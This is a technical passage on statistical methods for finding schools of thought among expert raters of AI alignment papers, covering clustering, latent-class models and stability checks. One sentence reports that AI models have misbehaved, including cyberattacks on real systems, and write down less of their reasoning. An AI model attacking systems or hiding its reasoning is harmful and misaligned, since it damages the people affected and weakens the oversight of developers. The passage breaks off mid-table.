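Gordon and Dahl looked for camps among economists using several clustering methods, which group people whose answers are similar overall. They found no division into a few groups of similar size, only weak evidence that three or four individuals differed from everyone else and from each other. They also calculated the correlation between each pair of economists' answers, after allowing for how the whole panel answered each question. The average correlation was 0.083. Sharing a department and sharing a PhD programme each added 0.008, and neither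 effect was distinguishable from zero.

Finally, they picked questions on which free-market and more interventionist economists might be expected to differ. If there were two camps, some panellists would consistently give the free-market answer and others would consistently oppose it. The answers were compatible with all panellists having the same probabilities of giving the free-market answer (*p* = 0.70).

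*Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* (Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy, 2016) reanalysed the survey when it had grown to nearly 200 questions. It used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of questions along which people differ most and gives each person a position on that axis. The method doesn't require a gap between groups.

Economists' survey answers revealed one robust axis, running from support for government intervention to support for free markets. Economists who thought the 2009 stimulus was worthwhile also tended to favour raising the minimum wage and to doubt that school vouchers improve education. The axis explained 10 to 12% of the variation in answers. With about 40 economists in each of two overlapping waves of the survey, an average axis would explain only about 2.5%.

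To test whether the main axis could be due to chance, Van Gunten and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the economists. This keeps the overall split on each question but removes any connection between answers to different questions. In 1,000 shuffles, the main axis never explained as much variation as it did in the real data. The 31 economists who took part in both waves also held consistent positions on this axis, with a correlation of 0.85 between waves. The correlation for a second axis was only 0.41, so the researchers didn't try to interpret it.

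Economists at saltwater departments were more interventionist than those at freshwater departments. Economists with Republican or conservative affiliations were more free-market than those with no affiliation. Department and political affiliation together accounted for 43% of the variation in positions, but training at a saltwater department made no significant difference. Economists who shared more co-authors tended to be closer together on the axis.

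| | Gordon and Dahl | Van Gunten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Economists analysed | 41 | 47 |
| Questions | 80 | Nearly 200 |
| Separate camps | None found | None found |
| Continuous axis | None found | One |
| Link to current department | None found | Yes, for saltwater against freshwater |
| Link to PhD programme | None found | None found |

The studies agree that economists don't form camps. Van Gunten and colleagues distinguish factions, separate groups with few people between them, from what they call alignment, where opinions on different questions go together but many people are in the middle. The axis they found had a large middle that included economists from both kinds of department. Clustering is a poor way to detect such an axis because it finds groups by the gaps between them. Their clustering also measured distance across all the questions, and most of the variation in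 answers was unrelated to the axis.

The results on departments conflict less than they seem to. Gordon and Dahl asked whether two economists in the same department agreed more than other pairs, and treated Harvard and MIT economists as members of different departments. Van Gunten and colleagues put both in the saltwater group. If neighbouring departments hold similar views, pooling them makes a difference between groups easier to detect.

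But besides finding no camps, Gordon and Dahl concluded that there was no evidence of a conservative–liberal divide, only idiosyncratic views. The later, longer survey contradicts that conclusion, although the organisers chose panellists partly for their political diversity, which may make the conservative–liberal axis look more important than it is among economists generally.

If alignment researchers resemble economists, they may range from theory-minded to experiment-minded without forming schools. A rater's current employer might then predict their place in that range better than the programme that trained them, and an analyst might have to pool similar employers to see any difference. This is only an analogy, and the economists answered policy questions rather than judging research.

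### Labour MPs: several blocs under one label

A study of legislators found the opposite result. *Identifying Intra-Party Voting Blocs in the UK House of Commons* (Spirling and Quinn, 2009) covers 424 Labour MPs during Tony Blair's first government, from 1997 to 2001. Labour MPs usually voted together, so the analysis used only the 198 votes on which they were not unanimous.

Spirling and Quinn used a Dirichlet-process mixture, a Bayesian model in which the analyst doesn't fix the number of groups. Before it takes any votes into account, the model in effect adds people one at a time. Person *i* joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one:

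P(person *i* starts a new group) = α / (*i* − 1 + α)

Larger values of α produce more groups. If α is 1, the 24th rater has a 1 in 24 chance of starting a new group. The votes then update these probabilities, so raters who vote alike tend to end up in the same group.

The model gave a probability of 0.88 that Labour had 11 or 12 blocs. Two loyalist blocs made up about 60% of the party and differed mainly over who should be Speaker of the House, a vote on which the party didn't instruct its MPs. A left-wing bloc that included Jeremy Corbyn opposed much of the government's programme. Other blocs rebelled over particular issues, such as welfare, gun control or the age of consent.

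The blocs didn't form a single line from loyal to rebellious. Two blocs could resemble the loyalists equally but differ in how much they resembled Corbyn's bloc. A single axis or the single label "Labour" would therefore have hidden differences between the blocs.

The figure of 0.88 depends on the model's assumptions, however. Spirling and Quinn wanted blocs whose members voted almost identically, so they chose a prior that gave a 76% chance that a bloc's probability of voting "aye" would be below 5% or above 95%. The model would therefore tend to break a group split 70 to 30 on many votes into smaller ones. Their prior for α also allowed for many blocs. These assumptions were reasonable for a disciplined party, but alignment raters are probably less consistent. In the example panel, even X approves papers like P only 90% of the time, so the same assumptions could divide X into several false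 schools.

Spirling and Quinn also warn against placing legislators on an axis when votes are strategic. The opposition usually voted against the government whatever the proposal. Labour's left-wing rebels sometimes voted against it too, but for opposite reasons, for example because a bill spent too little and not because it spent too much. A standard scaling method called NOMINATE gave these positions:

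| MP | Role | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| Giles Radice | Labour loyalist | −0.90 |
| John Prescott | Labour deputy leader | −0.85 |
| Dennis Skinner | Left-wing Labour rebel | −0.60 |
| Jeremy Corbyn | Left-wing Labour rebel | −0.56 |
| William Hague | Conservative leader | 0.90 |

If the scale ran from left to right, Corbyn would be closer to the Conservatives than Prescott was, which is the wrong way round. Two other scaling methods also misplaced the rebels, and principal components analysis did little better.

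Alignment raters have less reason to vote strategically, but they can also reject a paper for opposite reasons. One may think an experiment on a current model provides too little evidence about future systems, while another thinks the paper contains too much speculation about them. If the panel votes on many such papers, an axis could place these raters close together. Asking raters to give a short reason for each rejection would show when this happens.

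### Letting the model choose the number

A Dirichlet-process mixture can be fitted without fixing the number of schools in advance, but it tends to add tiny groups. With a fixed concentration parameter α, its prior favors very unequal splits. If 24 raters are divided into two groups, sizes of 1 and 23 are about six times as probable as sizes of 11 and 13 before any ratings are seen.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that if a Dirichlet process mixture has a fixed α and the true number of groups is finite, the probability it assigns to that number does not converge to one, however many people the data include. The result covers a wide range of models, for both continuous and discrete data. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that even when all the data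 come from one normal distribution, the model's probability that there is only one group falls to zero as the data increase.

Spirling and Quinn estimated α instead of fixing it. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can solve the problem, because the estimate of α shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. But its theorems cover certain models for continuous measurements, not yes-or-no votes, and if there is more than one group, they require the groups to be completely separated. At least two of the Labour blocs consisted of a single MP, and the model can't show whether these MPs were mavericks or leftovers of the kind Miller and Harrison describe.

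Another option is a mixture of finite mixtures, which puts a prior probability directly on each number of groups. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), this model converges on the true number for many common types of continuous data. Miller and Harrison caution that the estimate is likely to be much less accurate if the model misdescribes the groups, for example by ignoring differences in severity among raters in the same school.

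Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, applied a mixture of finite mixtures to 17 reviewers of 25 grant proposals. This is probably the closest published case to a panel of alignment raters, because a small group of experts judged the merit of research. The reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.1, then ranked their top six. Pearce and Erosheva modeled the scores and rankings together and found strong evidence for two classes of reviewers.

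One class had 16 reviewers and the other had one, Reviewer 8. One person isn't a school by the definition used here. Reviewer 8 was also one of two people whose scores were highly inconsistent with their rankings, so the second class may reflect carelessness or a misunderstanding instead of a different standard. Pearce and Erosheva suggest that the funder find out why this reviewer differed before deciding whether to consider the reviewer's views separately.

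The choice of prior may have mattered too. The number of classes the model found matched the prior's average both for the grant panel (two) and for a survey of 5,000 people's sushi preferences (eight). This could be a coincidence, especially with such a large survey, but an analyst with 17 reviewers should try other priors.

### A decision procedure

An analyst with a panel of alignment raters could proceed as follows:

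1. **Correct for severity.** Use comparisons, or include a severity term in every model.
2. **Look for any structure.** Find the main axis, then shuffle the votes on each paper among the people who rated it, as Van Gunten and colleagues did. Shuffling also breaks up differences in severity, so a panel of harsh and lenient raters could pass the test if the analyst skipped the first step.
3. **Compare an axis with groups.** Fit a model with one continuous axis and latent-class models with one to four classes, and see which best predicts held-out votes. Check for a gap between raters' positions, and for leftover correlations between votes inside each class.
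4. **Challenge the groups.** Every school should have several members. Roughly the same schools should appear under different priors and after resampling the raters and papers.

The result determines how the developer can use the ratings:

| Result | Evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable structure | Shuffled votes often produce an equally strong axis | One reward model for the whole panel |
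| One axis | The real axis is stronger than the shuffled ones, but there is no gap | Recruiting raters from the whole range and letting the reward depend on position |
| Discrete groups | There is a gap, and little correlation remains inside each group | A reward model for each school and an aggregation rule to combine them |

Finding no structure doesn't prove that all the raters share a standard, since a test on only 24 people could easily miss a mild split. To estimate which splits the test would miss, the analyst can simulate schools with smaller and smaller differences and rerun the test on each simulation. If the test finds no structure, the developer can still use declared affiliations to recruit a varied panel, but would have no evidence from the ratings for giving any affiliation its own share of the reward.

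If the raters differ along one axis, the developer shouldn't cut it in half and call the halves schools. On the smooth panel of 24, shifting the boundary from 50% to 60% pro-experiment votes would move about three raters to the other side, and neither boundary is better supported by the data. It makes more sense for the developer to estimate how the reward for a paper changes along the axis, and to report when raters at the two ends would rank papers differently.

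A finding of discrete groups needs the strongest evidence because it justifies the most complicated treatment. A falsely identified school can gain influence over the reward. If the grant funder had given both classes equal weight, Reviewer 8 would have counted for as much as the other 16 reviewers combined.

A small panel may not provide enough evidence to choose between an axis and groups. In that case, the developer can calculate the rewards both ways. If the two methods rank the papers in nearly the same order, the choice will make little difference to training. Otherwise, the developer can ask more raters to judge the papers that the methods rank differently.

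## Testing whether the inferred schools are stable

A model may divide a panel into two schools when slightly different data or settings would have divided it differently. To test for this, the analyst changes something that shouldn't matter, refits the model and checks whether the same raters are still grouped together. A developer shouldn't give an inferred school its own share of the reward if the school would disappear when two raters leave the panel.

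### Measuring how well two groupings agree

Co-membership is the share of refits in which two raters land in the same group. Two raters grouped together in 96 of 100 refits have a co-membership of 0.96. When the schools are stable, almost every pair has a co-membership close to 0 or 1. Many values near 0.5 suggest that the schools are unstable, because two raters assigned at random to two equal groups would be together about half the time.

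The analyst can also compare two groupings directly by counting the pairs they treat differently, as *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters* (2020) does to measure instability. But some agreement arises by chance, and the adjusted Rand index corrects for it:

index = (*T* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

- *T* is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings.
- *E* is the number expected by chance, which is the number of pairs together in one grouping times the number together in the other, divided by the number of all pairs.
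- *M* is the average of the two numbers multiplied in *E*.

In the example panel, employer and standard coincide for nine of the 12 raters. The raters form 66 pairs, of which 30 share an employer and 31 share a standard. Seventeen pairs share both: ten of X raters at Lab A, one of X raters at Institute B and six of Y raters at Institute B. By chance, about 14.1 pairs would share both (30 × 31 / 66), so the index is (17 − 14.1) / (30.5 − 14.1), or about 0.18.

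Nine matches out of 12 looks like much stronger agreement than an index of 0.18. This is because the analyst decides which employer to match with which standard after seeing the data, and with these group sizes even the worst possible split matches seven raters. The index also falls quickly on a small panel. Moving one of the 12 raters to the wrong school lowers it from 1 to 0.67, and moving two lowers it to about 0.4. On a panel of 24 with two equal schools, moving one rater lowers it only to 0.83.

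### Starting points and labels

The EM algorithm's result can depend on its starting point, so the analyst should compare all the runs with nearly the highest likelihood. If they all group the raters in the same way, the starting point doesn't matter. If they group the raters differently, several divisions fit the ratings about equally well, and reporting only the best run would hide this.

Runs can also agree on the schools but number them differently. Suppose standard X is school 1 in half the runs and school 2 in the other half. An analyst who averages approval rates by school number will find that both schools approve paper P 55% of the time and paper Q 60% of the time, so two opposed schools look identical. Co-membership and the adjusted Rand index avoid this problem because they don't depend on the numbering. To average approval rates, the analyst first has to match each run's schools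 to those of a reference run, choosing the matching with the most raters in common.

### Adding and dropping raters

A school might also depend on a few people who happened to join the panel. The usual check is the bootstrap, which imitates recruiting a new panel by drawing raters at random from the existing one. The same rater can be drawn more than once. The statistician Christian Hennig published a version in 2007 that gives each group its own score:

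1. Draw as many raters as the panel has, with repeats allowed, and refit the model.
2. For each original school, find the most similar group in the refit. Similarity is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of raters in both groups divided by the number in either.
3. Repeat many times and average each school's score.

If X and Y swap one member each, X keeps six of its seven members and gains one, so its score is 6/8, or 0.75. Y keeps four of its five and gains one, so its score is 4/6, or 0.67.

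That difference matters because analysts often use a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, the same swap would leave X stable and Y unstable, only because Y is smaller. *The effect of measurement error on clustering algorithms* (2020) counts a group as stable if it averages more than 0.7 over 50 samples. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) uses 200 samples and a cut-off of 0.75. Two of its three groups of Amazon reviews only just passed, with 0.76 and 0.77. The guide to the *latrend* software package (2024) recommends at least 100 samples.

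The cut-offs are also not far above what chance would produce in a panel this small. Lab A scores 0.63 against standard X, and shuffling the employer labels produced a match this close about a quarter of the time.

Bootstrapping can also create or remove small schools. A bootstrap sample of 24 raters leaves out about nine of them on average and includes about two of them three times or more. A rater drawn three times looks like a small school of three people who always give identical ratings. A group with only one member, like some of the blocs of Labour MPs, disappears from any sample that leaves that member out.

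Comparing two bootstrap samples with each other is harder still, because they share only about 40% of their members, according to *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* (2016). That would be ten raters out of 24. Using each fitted model to assign the raters missing from its sample solves this. A latent-class model can do so easily, because it calculates membership probabilities from any rater's votes. For a small panel, it's probably better to drop three or four raters at random without repeating any, refit the model and assign the dropped raters the same way.

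### Why a stable grouping can be wrong

Passing these tests doesn't show that the schools are real. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) studies algorithms that choose the grouping with the lowest value of an objective function. K-means, for example, minimises the squared distance between people and the centres of their groups. The paper proves that if one grouping has a clearly lower value than all others, the algorithm becomes stable as the sample grows, whether or not that grouping has the right number of groups.

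In one of their examples, k-means has to divide two well-separated groups of equal size into three. It must split one of the real groups, and chance differences between samples determine which, so the result is unstable. Analysts rely on this when they treat instability as a warning of too many groups. But if one group is slightly larger, k-means will split that one every time, given enough data, and the result will be stable even though three groups are too many. Real schools are rarely exactly equal in size, so the warning could easily fail.

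Inferred groups can also look stable when the data contain no real groups. Ben-David and colleagues show that k-means is stable for any number of groups when people are spread evenly along a line. In the smooth panel of 24, for example, raters are spread evenly from 10% to 90% pro-experiment votes, and k-means with two groups splits them near 50%. By a rough calculation, resampling the raters typically moves the split by about five percentage points, so one or two raters switch groups. Both false schools would score close to 0.9 on Hennig's test.

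*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) reports that, for k-means, stability can generally reveal only that there are too many groups. Even then, too many groups can still look stable, as the example with unequal groups shows. The bootstrap is therefore more useful for rejecting schools than for confirming them. An analyst can make it more informative by fitting a model with one continuous axis, simulating panels from that model and running the same test on them. If the false schools found in the simulated panels score as high as the schools found in the real panel, the stability of the real panel's schools isn't evidence that they exist.

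### Changing the papers

To test whether the schools depend on the choice of papers, the analyst can split the papers into two halves with a similar mix of topics and group the raters separately on each half. Some raters will change groups even if the schools are real, because ratings of half the papers give less evidence about each rater.

In the example panel, suppose each half has one experiment like P and one theoretical argument like Q, and the analyst knows the true approval rates. About 20% of raters, most of them Y raters, would still land in different schools on the two halves. With three papers of each kind in each half, about 5% would. The analyst can use the fitted model to simulate how many raters would change schools, and the observed number is a concern only if it is clearly higher.

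A random split can't detect schools that exist for only one topic. To look for these, the analyst can fit the model separately to ratings of interpretability papers and ratings of papers on another subject, such as testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour. If the two fits group the raters in unrelated ways, the raters' disagreements depend on the topic, and a single list of schools would misdescribe how they judge research as a whole.

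### Changing the algorithm

Groups that are stable under resampling may still change under a different clustering method. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) sorted cities into 17 groups by their patterns of growth. Eleven groups had an average Jaccard score above 0.7 when the researchers resampled the cities, but only four were also stable across clustering methods. The same two tests can be applied to schools inferred from raters' scores.

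Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, provide evidence closer to the task of grouping raters. They looked for shared perspectives, which they call voices, in two sets of annotations. In one, 784 people marked sentences from news articles as biased or not. In the other, 398 people said whether they agreed with sentences about global warming. The method had three stages:

1. Train a language model to predict each person's annotation from the text and an anonymous identifier. The model never saw anyone's politics, age or education.
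2. Take the model's internal numbers for each annotation and, in some versions, compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the results, and only then compare the clusters with the annotators' politics and education.

Vitsakis and colleagues tried six model designs and three clustering algorithms, with the numbers either uncompressed or compressed in one of two ways. They tested two to 19 clusters and chose the number with the best silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. With k-means on the news sentences, nine of the 18 set-ups scored best at 19 clusters, the most they tested, so the best number might be higher.

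Different quality measures also favoured different set-ups. The table shows three set-ups that used k-means on the news sentences, each with 19 clusters. Purity is the share of a cluster that has the cluster's most common label, such as "left-leaning", averaged across clusters. A cluster is distinctive if its political mix differs enough from that of the whole dataset.

| Model design and compression | Silhouette | Political purity | Educational purity | Politically distinctive clusters |
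|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-Encoder, principal components | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 15% |
| Encoder-Encoder, UMAP (a non-linear method) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 37% |
| Unpooled Cross Attention, none | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 16% |

The clusters with the highest purity had almost no separation. Vitsakis and colleagues found purity inconclusive and picked the UMAP version of Encoder-Encoder for closer study. Purity is also easy to inflate because a cluster with a single member is always pure, and one set-up with 862 clusters had a perfect score.

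Changing the clustering algorithm changed the number of clusters drastically, even with the same model design and with UMAP throughout:

| Data and model design | k-means | Gaussian mixture | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Encoder-Encoder | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| News, Unpooled Cross Attention | 19 | 5 | 862 |
| News, Pooled Cross Attention | 12 | 5 | 218 |
| Global warming, Encoder-Encoder | 15 | 5 | 4 |

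A Gaussian mixture allows clusters of different shapes, and HDBSCAN looks for dense regions. Vitsakis and colleagues preferred k-means because the other two generally gave worse scores or too many clusters to examine by hand. This is a reasonable way to choose a clustering method for exploring data, but it means the number of voices depended heavily on the method.

Some of the clusters suggest shared outlooks. Republicans made up 21% of the annotators but contributed 66% of the annotations in one cluster on global warming. But Vitsakis and colleagues chose their examples from a single clustering run, which could contain unusual clusters by chance. The clusters also consist of annotations, so one person's annotations can be spread over several clusters. To find schools, an analyst would have to cluster the people.

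*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) clusters annotators in 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech covering 18 languages. It measures how often each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, then applies k-means to those agreement rates. Models trained on the clusters' labels classified text better than models trained on the majority vote or on each individual annotator's labels.

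Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who had labelled any text, so that every text could have a label from each cluster. For example, they divided 11 annotators of Nigerian Pidgin into three clusters because each text had at least three annotators. Hiring more annotators per text could therefore have raised the number of clusters without any change in people's views. They also tested their models against majority labels, so better scores don't show that the clusters captured real minority views.

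An analyst who groups alignment raters should try at least two algorithms and compare which raters each one groups together, as well as how many groups it finds. If the best number of groups is at the edge of the search range, the analyst should widen the range. The analyst should not choose a grouping because it best matches raters' employers, since the aim is to infer schools from ratings.

### Ratings that arrive gradually

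If a panel's ratings arrive over many months, the resulting groups can depend on when the analyst fitted the model. For example, Polis, an online platform for public consultation, sorts participants into opinion groups while they are still voting on short statements written by the organisers or by each other, so the groups can change as votes come in.

To group participants, the Polis software (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) places them on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, then runs k-means with two to five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette score. The best-scoring number can change briefly as votes come in, so the software adopts a new one only after it scores best four times in a row. It also starts each update from the previous result to save computing time.

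In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and recomputed the number of groups in 112 of them from the final votes, without using the earlier results.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Recomputed from the final votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | 18% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |

The recomputed number of groups matched the original in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are better. Gelauff also couldn't recover who belonged to which group, because the exported data omit the intermediate results that the final groups depend on.

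Testing different random starting points would not have revealed this problem. When Gelauff ran the grouping from six random starts in each of 180 conversations, the results were identical in 97.8% of cases. The software was consistent when given the same history, but the published data omitted that history.

Other choices in the software also affect the groups. It fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It also uses principal components analysis, which Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* wasn't designed for yes-or-no data. Grossi adds that k-means can put someone in a group whose centre is far from their views. Polis also normally can't report a single group, because its search starts at two. The Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, says there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups.

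An analyst can avoid most of these problems by fitting the model from scratch each time, leaving out missing votes, and allowing the result to be a single school. The developer should save the ratings, settings and result of every fit so that someone else can reproduce the grouping used for any past reward.

### When raters change their minds

Even a reliable grouping can become outdated. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work by breaking them into components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models write down less of their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Another is that models have misbehaved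 in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). But after months of studying networks' neurons, Cammarata became more optimistic about understanding networks directly (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026). An analyst who treated interpretability researchers as one school in 2024 might now find that they disagree about which papers are useful.

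These are statements about what to work on, and a researcher can change projects without changing how they judge a paper. The economists' positions correlated at 0.85 between two waves of their survey, so an expert's general outlook may last longer than their current priorities.

If all members of a school change their standards together, co-membership won't reveal it, because the same raters will still agree with each other. But the reward model will predict what they used to like. To detect this, the panel needs anchor papers, a fixed set that every rater scores again in each round. New papers alone aren't enough, because lower scores could mean that the papers got worse. With ten anchor experiments, the seven X raters would cast 70 votes per round. That would probably be enough to detect a fall in their approval rate from 90% to 75%, but not to 85%.

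Without public data on alignment ratings, it's hard to know how often to refit the model. Both interpretability teams described a change that took about a year, so with an annual refit, the reward could miss an entire change until the next refit. Refitting every six months is a sensible starting point. The developer should also refit when scores on the anchor papers shift, when many raters join or leave, or when the panel starts judging a new AI system whose papers are very different from those it judged before.

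### What to do when a check fails

If only one or two raters keep moving between groups, the schools may be sound and those raters may simply fit them poorly. Wider failures call for a different description of the panel, and co-membership can help the analyst choose one. Suppose a model with three schools gives these average co-memberships (the figures are invented):

| | School 1 | School 2 | School 3 |
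|---|---|---|---|
| School 1 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| School 2 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| School 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Raters often move between Schools 1 and 2, but hardly ever into or out of School 3. The analyst should merge Schools 1 and 2, refit the model with two schools and repeat the checks. Merging loses little if the two schools also approve similar papers. If their approval rates differ a lot, the panel may be too small to separate them, and the analyst should say so when reporting the merger.

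When co-membership falls gradually as raters' views get further apart, there is no clear place to divide them, and it makes more sense to report each rater's position on an axis. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) grouped people who had labelled how sentences relate to each other. Its three clusters had low, medium and high agreement with the majority, which a single number per person could have expressed. But an axis can leave out other differences, such as those between two of these annotators, one of whom favoured the label for comparisons and the other the label for causes and conditions.

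If several quite different groupings fit about equally well, the developer can calculate each paper's reward under every grouping and average the results, weighting each grouping by how often the method produced it. Suppose 70 of 100 refits give one grouping, under which a paper's reward is 0.6, and the other 30 give a grouping under which it is 0.2. The average is 0.48. The weights are not the probabilities that the groupings are correct. Because the two rewards are so far apart, this paper also needs more raters.

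## Raters who fit more than one school

Even when its schools are stable, a panel may include straddling raters, whose scores fit more than one school or fit none well. The analyst needs to find out why, because a rater who has scored too few papers needs different treatment from one who applies different standards to different kinds of research.

### Four kinds of straddling rater

In the example panel, X raters approve 90% of papers like P (experiments) and 30% of papers like Q (theoretical arguments), and Y raters approve 20% and 90%. On the same papers, straddling raters might look like this:

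| Kind of rater | Approves papers like P | Approves papers like Q | Evidence that would identify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few ratings | Unknown | Unknown | Further ratings fit one school well |
| Middle position | 55% | 60% | Repeated ratings match, and both approval rates stay between those of X and Y |
| Two standards | 90% | 90% | Votes on experiments fit X, and votes on theoretical arguments fit Y |
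| Inconsistent | 50% | 50% | Repeated ratings often differ, even on papers that both schools judge alike |

Raters who fall between schools and raters who are inconsistent have similar approval rates, so the analyst needs them to rate some papers more than once to tell them apart. These papers should include some that are clearly sound and some that are clearly flawed. A rater who falls between schools may waver between an experiment and a theoretical argument, but should still reject the flawed papers each time.

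A rater with two standards can also look like someone who approves everything. Papers like R help distinguish the two, because both schools approve only 42% of them. A rater who approves nearly all of these too is probably just lenient. A rater might also apply the two standards by topic instead of by method, so the analyst should compare votes by topic too.

### How a latent-class model misreads them

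A latent-class model handles a shortage of ratings reasonably well. After one approval of each kind, the membership probability for X is only 68%, which leaves the rater's school uncertain. The model does worse with raters who really do fit more than one school, because it assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one.

Suppose a rater with two standards approves five papers like P and five like Q. Before any votes, the odds that a rater belongs to X are 7 to 5, or 1.4. Each pair of approvals multiplies them by

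(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.9) = 1.5

After five pairs, the odds in favor of X are 1.4 × 1.5⁵, or 10.6, so the membership probability for X is 91%. But an X rater would approve all five theoretical arguments only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). The probability is high because Y fits even worse. A Y rater would approve all five experiments only 0.03% of the time.

The error carries over into predictions. Weighting the two schools' approval rates by the membership probabilities gives this rater a 35% chance of approving the next theoretical argument, even though they have approved all five so far. The classification is also fragile, because if the rater had rejected one of the experiments, the model would put them in Y with a probability of 77%.

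Extra votes can make the classification of a middle rater worse. The votes favour X about as often as Y, but the running total still drifts away from zero by chance, as the lead does in a long series of coin tosses. After five pairs, the model gives one school a probability above 90% for about 65% of middle raters. After 20 pairs, it does so for more than 80%, and which school that is depends mostly on chance. A rater who tossed a coin for all ten votes would get a membership probability above 90% for one school about 70% of the time.

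### Checking person fit

A membership probability compares the schools with each other. To find out whether the best of them describes the rater at all, the analyst needs a measure of person fit, which psychologists developed to find exam or survey answers that don't follow the usual pattern. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives the formula for a popular one, *l*_z. For a rater and a school that approves paper *j* with probability πⱼ, it is

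*l*_z = Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − πⱼ)*v*ⱼ / √(Σⱼ πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)*v*ⱼ²), where *v*ⱼ = ln(πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ))

Here *x*ⱼ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The result is how many standard deviations the log-likelihood of the rater's votes is above or below the average for members of the school. Roughly 5% of genuine members should score below about −1.6.

For the rater with two standards, *l*_z under X is −1.1, which wouldn't raise concern. The rater approved every experiment, as X raters usually do, and those votes partly hide the unusual ones on theory. On the five theoretical arguments alone, *l*_z is −3.4. The analyst should therefore calculate person fit separately for each kind of paper, since the overall figure would need about 12 pairs to fall below −1.6.

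The 5% figure is unreliable for a rater with only ten votes, and it assumes that the analyst knows where the rater belongs. Sinharay explains that when researchers estimate an examinee's ability from the same answers, *l*_z varies less than it should and misses some misfits. Choosing a rater's school from the votes under test creates a similar problem. von Davier and Molenaar (2003), in *A Person-Fit Index for Polytomous Rasch Models, Latent Class Models*, proposed an index for models with classes. Emons, Glas and colleagues (2003), in *Person fit in order-restricted latent class models*, simulated answers from the fitted model and checked whether the real ones looked unusual by comparison. In their tests, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended level. Simulation is probably the better choice for a small panel.

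Raters who fit more than one school can also distort the estimates used to judge their fit. If the rater with two standards joins the seven X raters with a weight of 0.91, X's estimated approval rate for theoretical arguments rises from 30% to about 38%, which makes the rater appear to fit X better than they do. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* (Braeken and van Laar, 2025) addresses this by adding a class for people who answer at random, so that those random answers have less influence on the main model.

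Adding a class helps detect only the behaviour that class describes. If the analyst adds a class of random voters and expects it to contain 10% of raters, the rater with two standards still has an 82% probability of belonging to X and an 11% probability of being a random voter. If the added class instead approves 90% of both kinds of paper, the rater has a 98% probability of belonging to it. A poor *l*_z can reveal many kinds of misfit but doesn't identify which one is present. *Practical Person-Fit Assessment with the Linear FA Model* gives this warning about such indices in general. The analyst still has to look at the repeats and the votes by topic, or ask the rater.

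### Partial membership

The simplest way to handle raters who fit more than one school is to use their membership probabilities as fractional weights, as the EM algorithm does. But having a 60% chance of belonging to school X is different from being 60% X. *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard, 2007) illustrates the difference with ancestry. Someone with ancestors from two populations has genes from both, so their mixed membership isn't uncertainty about which one they belong to.

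Erosheva and colleagues studied the grade-of-membership model, which gives each person a share in every group. With two schools, the two models assign these probabilities to a rater's full set of votes:

- **Latent class:** η × Πⱼ(probability of vote *j* under X) + (1 − η) × Πⱼ(probability of vote *j* under Y)
- **Grade of membership:** Πⱼ[*g* × (probability of vote *j* under X) + (1 − *g*) × (probability of vote *j* under Y)]

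In the latent-class model, each rater belongs to one school for all their votes, and η is again X's share of the raters. In the grade-of-membership model, *g* is a rater's own share of X, and the rater in effect draws a new school for each paper. A rater with *g* = 0.5 approves 55% of papers like P and 60% of papers like Q, which matches the middle rater in the table.

The grade-of-membership model is less suitable for a rater who applies different schools' standards to different kinds of paper. Erosheva and colleagues prove that the model, with *K* groups and *J* items, is equivalent to a latent-class model with *K*ᴶ classes whose sizes follow a fixed pattern. With two schools, X and Y, and ten papers, there are 1,024 classes, one for each way of assigning the papers to schools. Suppose five papers are experiments and five are theoretical arguments. The class that assigns the experiments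 to X and the theoretical arguments to Y has the same probability as any other class that assigns five papers to each school, so the model can't capture that the rater chooses a standard by the kind of paper.

Giving the rater a separate share for each kind of paper solves this. The table shows the three methods applied to the rater who approved all ten papers.

| Method | Probability of the ten approvals | Predicted approval of next experiment | Predicted approval of next theoretical argument |
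|---|---|---|---|
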